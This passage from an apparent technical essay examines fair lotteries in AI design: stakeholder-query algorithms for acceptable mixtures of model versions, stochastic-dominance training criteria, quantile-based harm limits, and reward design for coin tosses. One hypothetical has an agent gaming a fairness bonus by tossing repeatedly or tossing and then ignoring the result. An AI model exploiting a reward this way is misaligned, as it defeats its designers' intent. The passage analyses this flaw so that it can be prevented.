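Researchers have begun to ask stakeholders directly about lotteries. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, imagine a developer who can deploy a random mixture of several versions of a system. Each stakeholder accepts a mixture if its expected utility for her meets her minimum standard. The developer doesn't know these utilities or standards and can ask only whether a stakeholder would accept a particular mixture.

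| Stakeholder | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Minimum | 25% / 60% / 15% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

All three stakeholders accept the mixture, but at most two accept any single version. A developer who ranks lotteries by the number of people who accept them therefore prefers the mixture to every version in it. This violates dominance over the developer's own ranking of versions, even though each stakeholder maximizes expected utility. The preference for mixing comes from counting acceptances and doesn't require anyone to care about chances.

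Choo and colleagues' learning algorithm depends on linear utility. It first asks a stakeholder whether she accepts each version on its own. Under linear utility, her answer changes exactly once as the developer moves probability from a version she rejects to one she accepts. The algorithm finds the point of change by repeatedly halving the interval, and a few such points determine her whole set of acceptable mixtures. With m versions and utilities known to lie on a grid with spacing ε, the number of questions per stakeholder grows in proportion to m log(1/ε). Choo and colleagues defend linearity by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and its wide use in reinforcement learning and game theory.

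Suppose the parent ranks the children's wins equally, k is 1, and she accepts a lottery if V is at least 0.2. She then accepts any draw that gives Abigail a chance between about 28% and 72%, but rejects both outright gifts. An algorithm that learns her standard by asking only about the outright gifts would infer from her two rejections that no lottery is acceptable, although a fair coin would satisfy her.

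Some standards are exactly linear in a lottery's probabilities. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a strict chatbot that answers 0.2% of risky prompts harmfully and refuses 12% of harmless requests. A lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. If two thirds of conversations go to the strict version, the rates are about 0.47% and 8.7%, which meet a safety team's limit of 0.5% and a hospital's limit of 9%. Both rates are averages over conversations, so they combine linearly regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. If a regulator also limits harmful answers to 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version, but the hospital's limit allows at most 70%. No mixture then satisfies everyone, and Teh and Goldberg look for one that the fewest stakeholders reject.

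Some of Teh and Goldberg's results hold without linear utility. If a developer questions a random sample of stakeholders and finds the best mixture for them, the sample size needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the total number of stakeholders. This is also true for nonlinear acceptance rules, as long as their Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of flexibility, is not too high. With two options, rules like the parent's accept an interval of odds and have dimension 2, so the guarantee is the same as for linear rules. The warning about fixed samples also holds without linearity. With at least three versions, a method without randomness that questions only K of n people can leave n − K more people dissatisfied than necessary. Teh and Goldberg do use linearity in their exact algorithm for a small number of versions, in their proof that a mixture of few versions can suffice, and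 in a faster method based on linear programming.

Their companion paper, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026), measures how far a mixture is from satisfying each person instead of counting rejections. It assumes linearity as a modeling choice and does not claim that everyone obeys expected utility. Some restriction is unavoidable, because if people could accept any set of lotteries, finitely many answers about some lotteries would imply nothing about the others. A designer who expects preferences like the parent's could assume that acceptable sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable lotteries is acceptable. The search would then have to start from a lottery such as a fair coin flip instead of from the sure options.

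### Dominance as a training criterion

Dominance leaves many lotteries unranked, so it can't select a single best policy. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2026) generalizes dominance to compare any two random quantities. Other researchers require only that training produce a policy that dominates the starting policy.

Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, apply this requirement to every user. A new policy dominates the old one for a user if it has at least as high an expected reward under every reward function consistent with her ranking of outputs. The method therefore needs only rankings. If every user ranks output z at least as high as output y, moving probability from y to z cannot lower any user's expected reward, or any measure of social welfare that never decreases when an individual's expected reward rises.

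The method was tested in a simulation where a robot moves from one point to another. Both rankers preferred short routes, but only one preferred to avoid certain grey regions. The table gives changes in reward, measured in standard deviations of the original policy's reward. The last two columns show how many new routes can be paired with old ones so that the ranker prefers the new route in each pair.

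| Method | Change for ranker 1 | Change for ranker 2 | Pairs, ranker 1 | Pairs, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of true rewards | 0.843 | −0.404 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play on preferences | 1.800 | −0.223 | 100% | 41.0% |
| Dominance for every ranker | 0.620 | 0.438 | 100% | 98.8% |

Only the dominance method helped both rankers, although the first ranker would have gained more under either alternative. The dominance method also kept both kinds of route in use, while the weighted sum led to only one. The evidence comes from one small environment with two rankers, so it shows that the idea can work but not that it scales to language models.

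For Abigail and Benjamin, the criterion protects the chance each child had under the old policy. Suppose that policy gives Abigail the treat 50% of the time, Benjamin 10%, and nobody 40%, and each child would rather the other had it than nobody. The criterion lets the designer give the wasted 40% to either child, so the final split could be 90:10 or 50:50. Once the treat always goes to someone, no further change is allowed, because any change would hurt one child. The criterion therefore preserves a fair toss if the old policy already used one, but it also preserves favouritism.

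Chittepu and colleagues use dominance to limit harm. Earlier methods train a separate cost model to score harmfulness and require the average cost to stay below a limit, but an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose the old policy always has a cost of 1, and a new one has a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 50 in the rest. The average falls from 1 to 0.5, although the worst cases are much worse. Chittepu and colleagues therefore want the new policy to have lower costs at every quantile (the cost below which a given share of cases falls).

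In practice, they constrain a weaker quantity, which adds up the improvements across quantiles and ignores the quantiles that got worse. In this example it equals 0.99, which looks excellent even though the new policy does not have dominantly lower costs. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't certify dominance. A strict test would add up the deteriorations instead, here 0.01 × 49 = 0.49, and require the total to be zero. Their trained models were still about as helpful as models trained with a limit on average cost, and less harmful, including on a separate set of test prompts. Their objective for helpfulness still includes the divergence penalty, so the method breaks dominance over rewards while encouraging dominance over costs.

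Some methods apply dominance to quantities that nobody has preferences about. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an approach by Melnyk and colleagues that uses the log ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy. Training pushes the distribution of these ratios for good responses to dominate the distribution for bad ones. This helps separate good responses from bad ones, but it is unrelated to whether a user would like a coin toss between two good ones.

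### Options for a designer

A designer who agrees with the parent can include the procedure in the outcome and reward it. Suppose either child's win earns 10 and tossing a fair coin earns 0.1. A toss followed by a win then earns 10.1, and the reward is scalar and Markov. But the agent also earns 0.1 for every further toss, so eleven tosses and a win earn 11.1. The reward also doesn't make the toss binding. If Abigail's win earns 10.05, the agent tosses the coin, collects the 0.1 and gives her the treat however the coin lands. The designer has to restrict the bonus to a first toss whose winner gets the treat, which requires a record of what has happened and an advance decision about what counts as fair. Someone who wants fairness only to break ties can use the lexicographic rewards of Shakerinava and colleagues, where the first entry scores who wins and the second scores the fairness of the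 draw.

Learning from comparisons between lotteries leaves that decision to the raters. Suppose 70% of them choose a fair toss over an outright gift to Abigail, and 90% choose it over a gift to Benjamin. If log odds measure differences in the parent's V, the first comparison gives k/4 − d/2 = ln(7/3) and the second gives k/4 + d/2 = ln 9. So k is about 6.1 and d about 1.35, and the best draw gives Abigail a 61% chance. The fitted formula also predicts that 79% of raters will choose Abigail over Benjamin in a direct comparison, which the designer can check. This method can require a lot of data, because a quadratic formula with a separate term for each pair of outputs needs 4,950 such terms for 100 outputs, and a language model has vastly more outputs than that. The designer would need a general way to recognize when two outputs favour different people with similar claims. Raters would also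 have to understand the lotteries, and if they chose the toss because they disliked responsibility, a policy trained on their answers would inherit that dislike.

Imposing dominance is the easiest option, since maximizing expected reward already does it. But the system can then never value a chance in itself, and tiny errors in the rewards can change its choice completely. If 501 of 1,000 raters favour the older of two children, the fitted gap is 0.004, and a policy that maximizes expected reward gives the older child the treat every time. The designer can add a rule to toss a coin whenever the gap is within the margin of error, which lowers expected reward by only 0.002 here. Under this rule the tossing stops once enough comparisons confirm the gap, however small, whereas the parent keeps tossing as long as the gap is below k.
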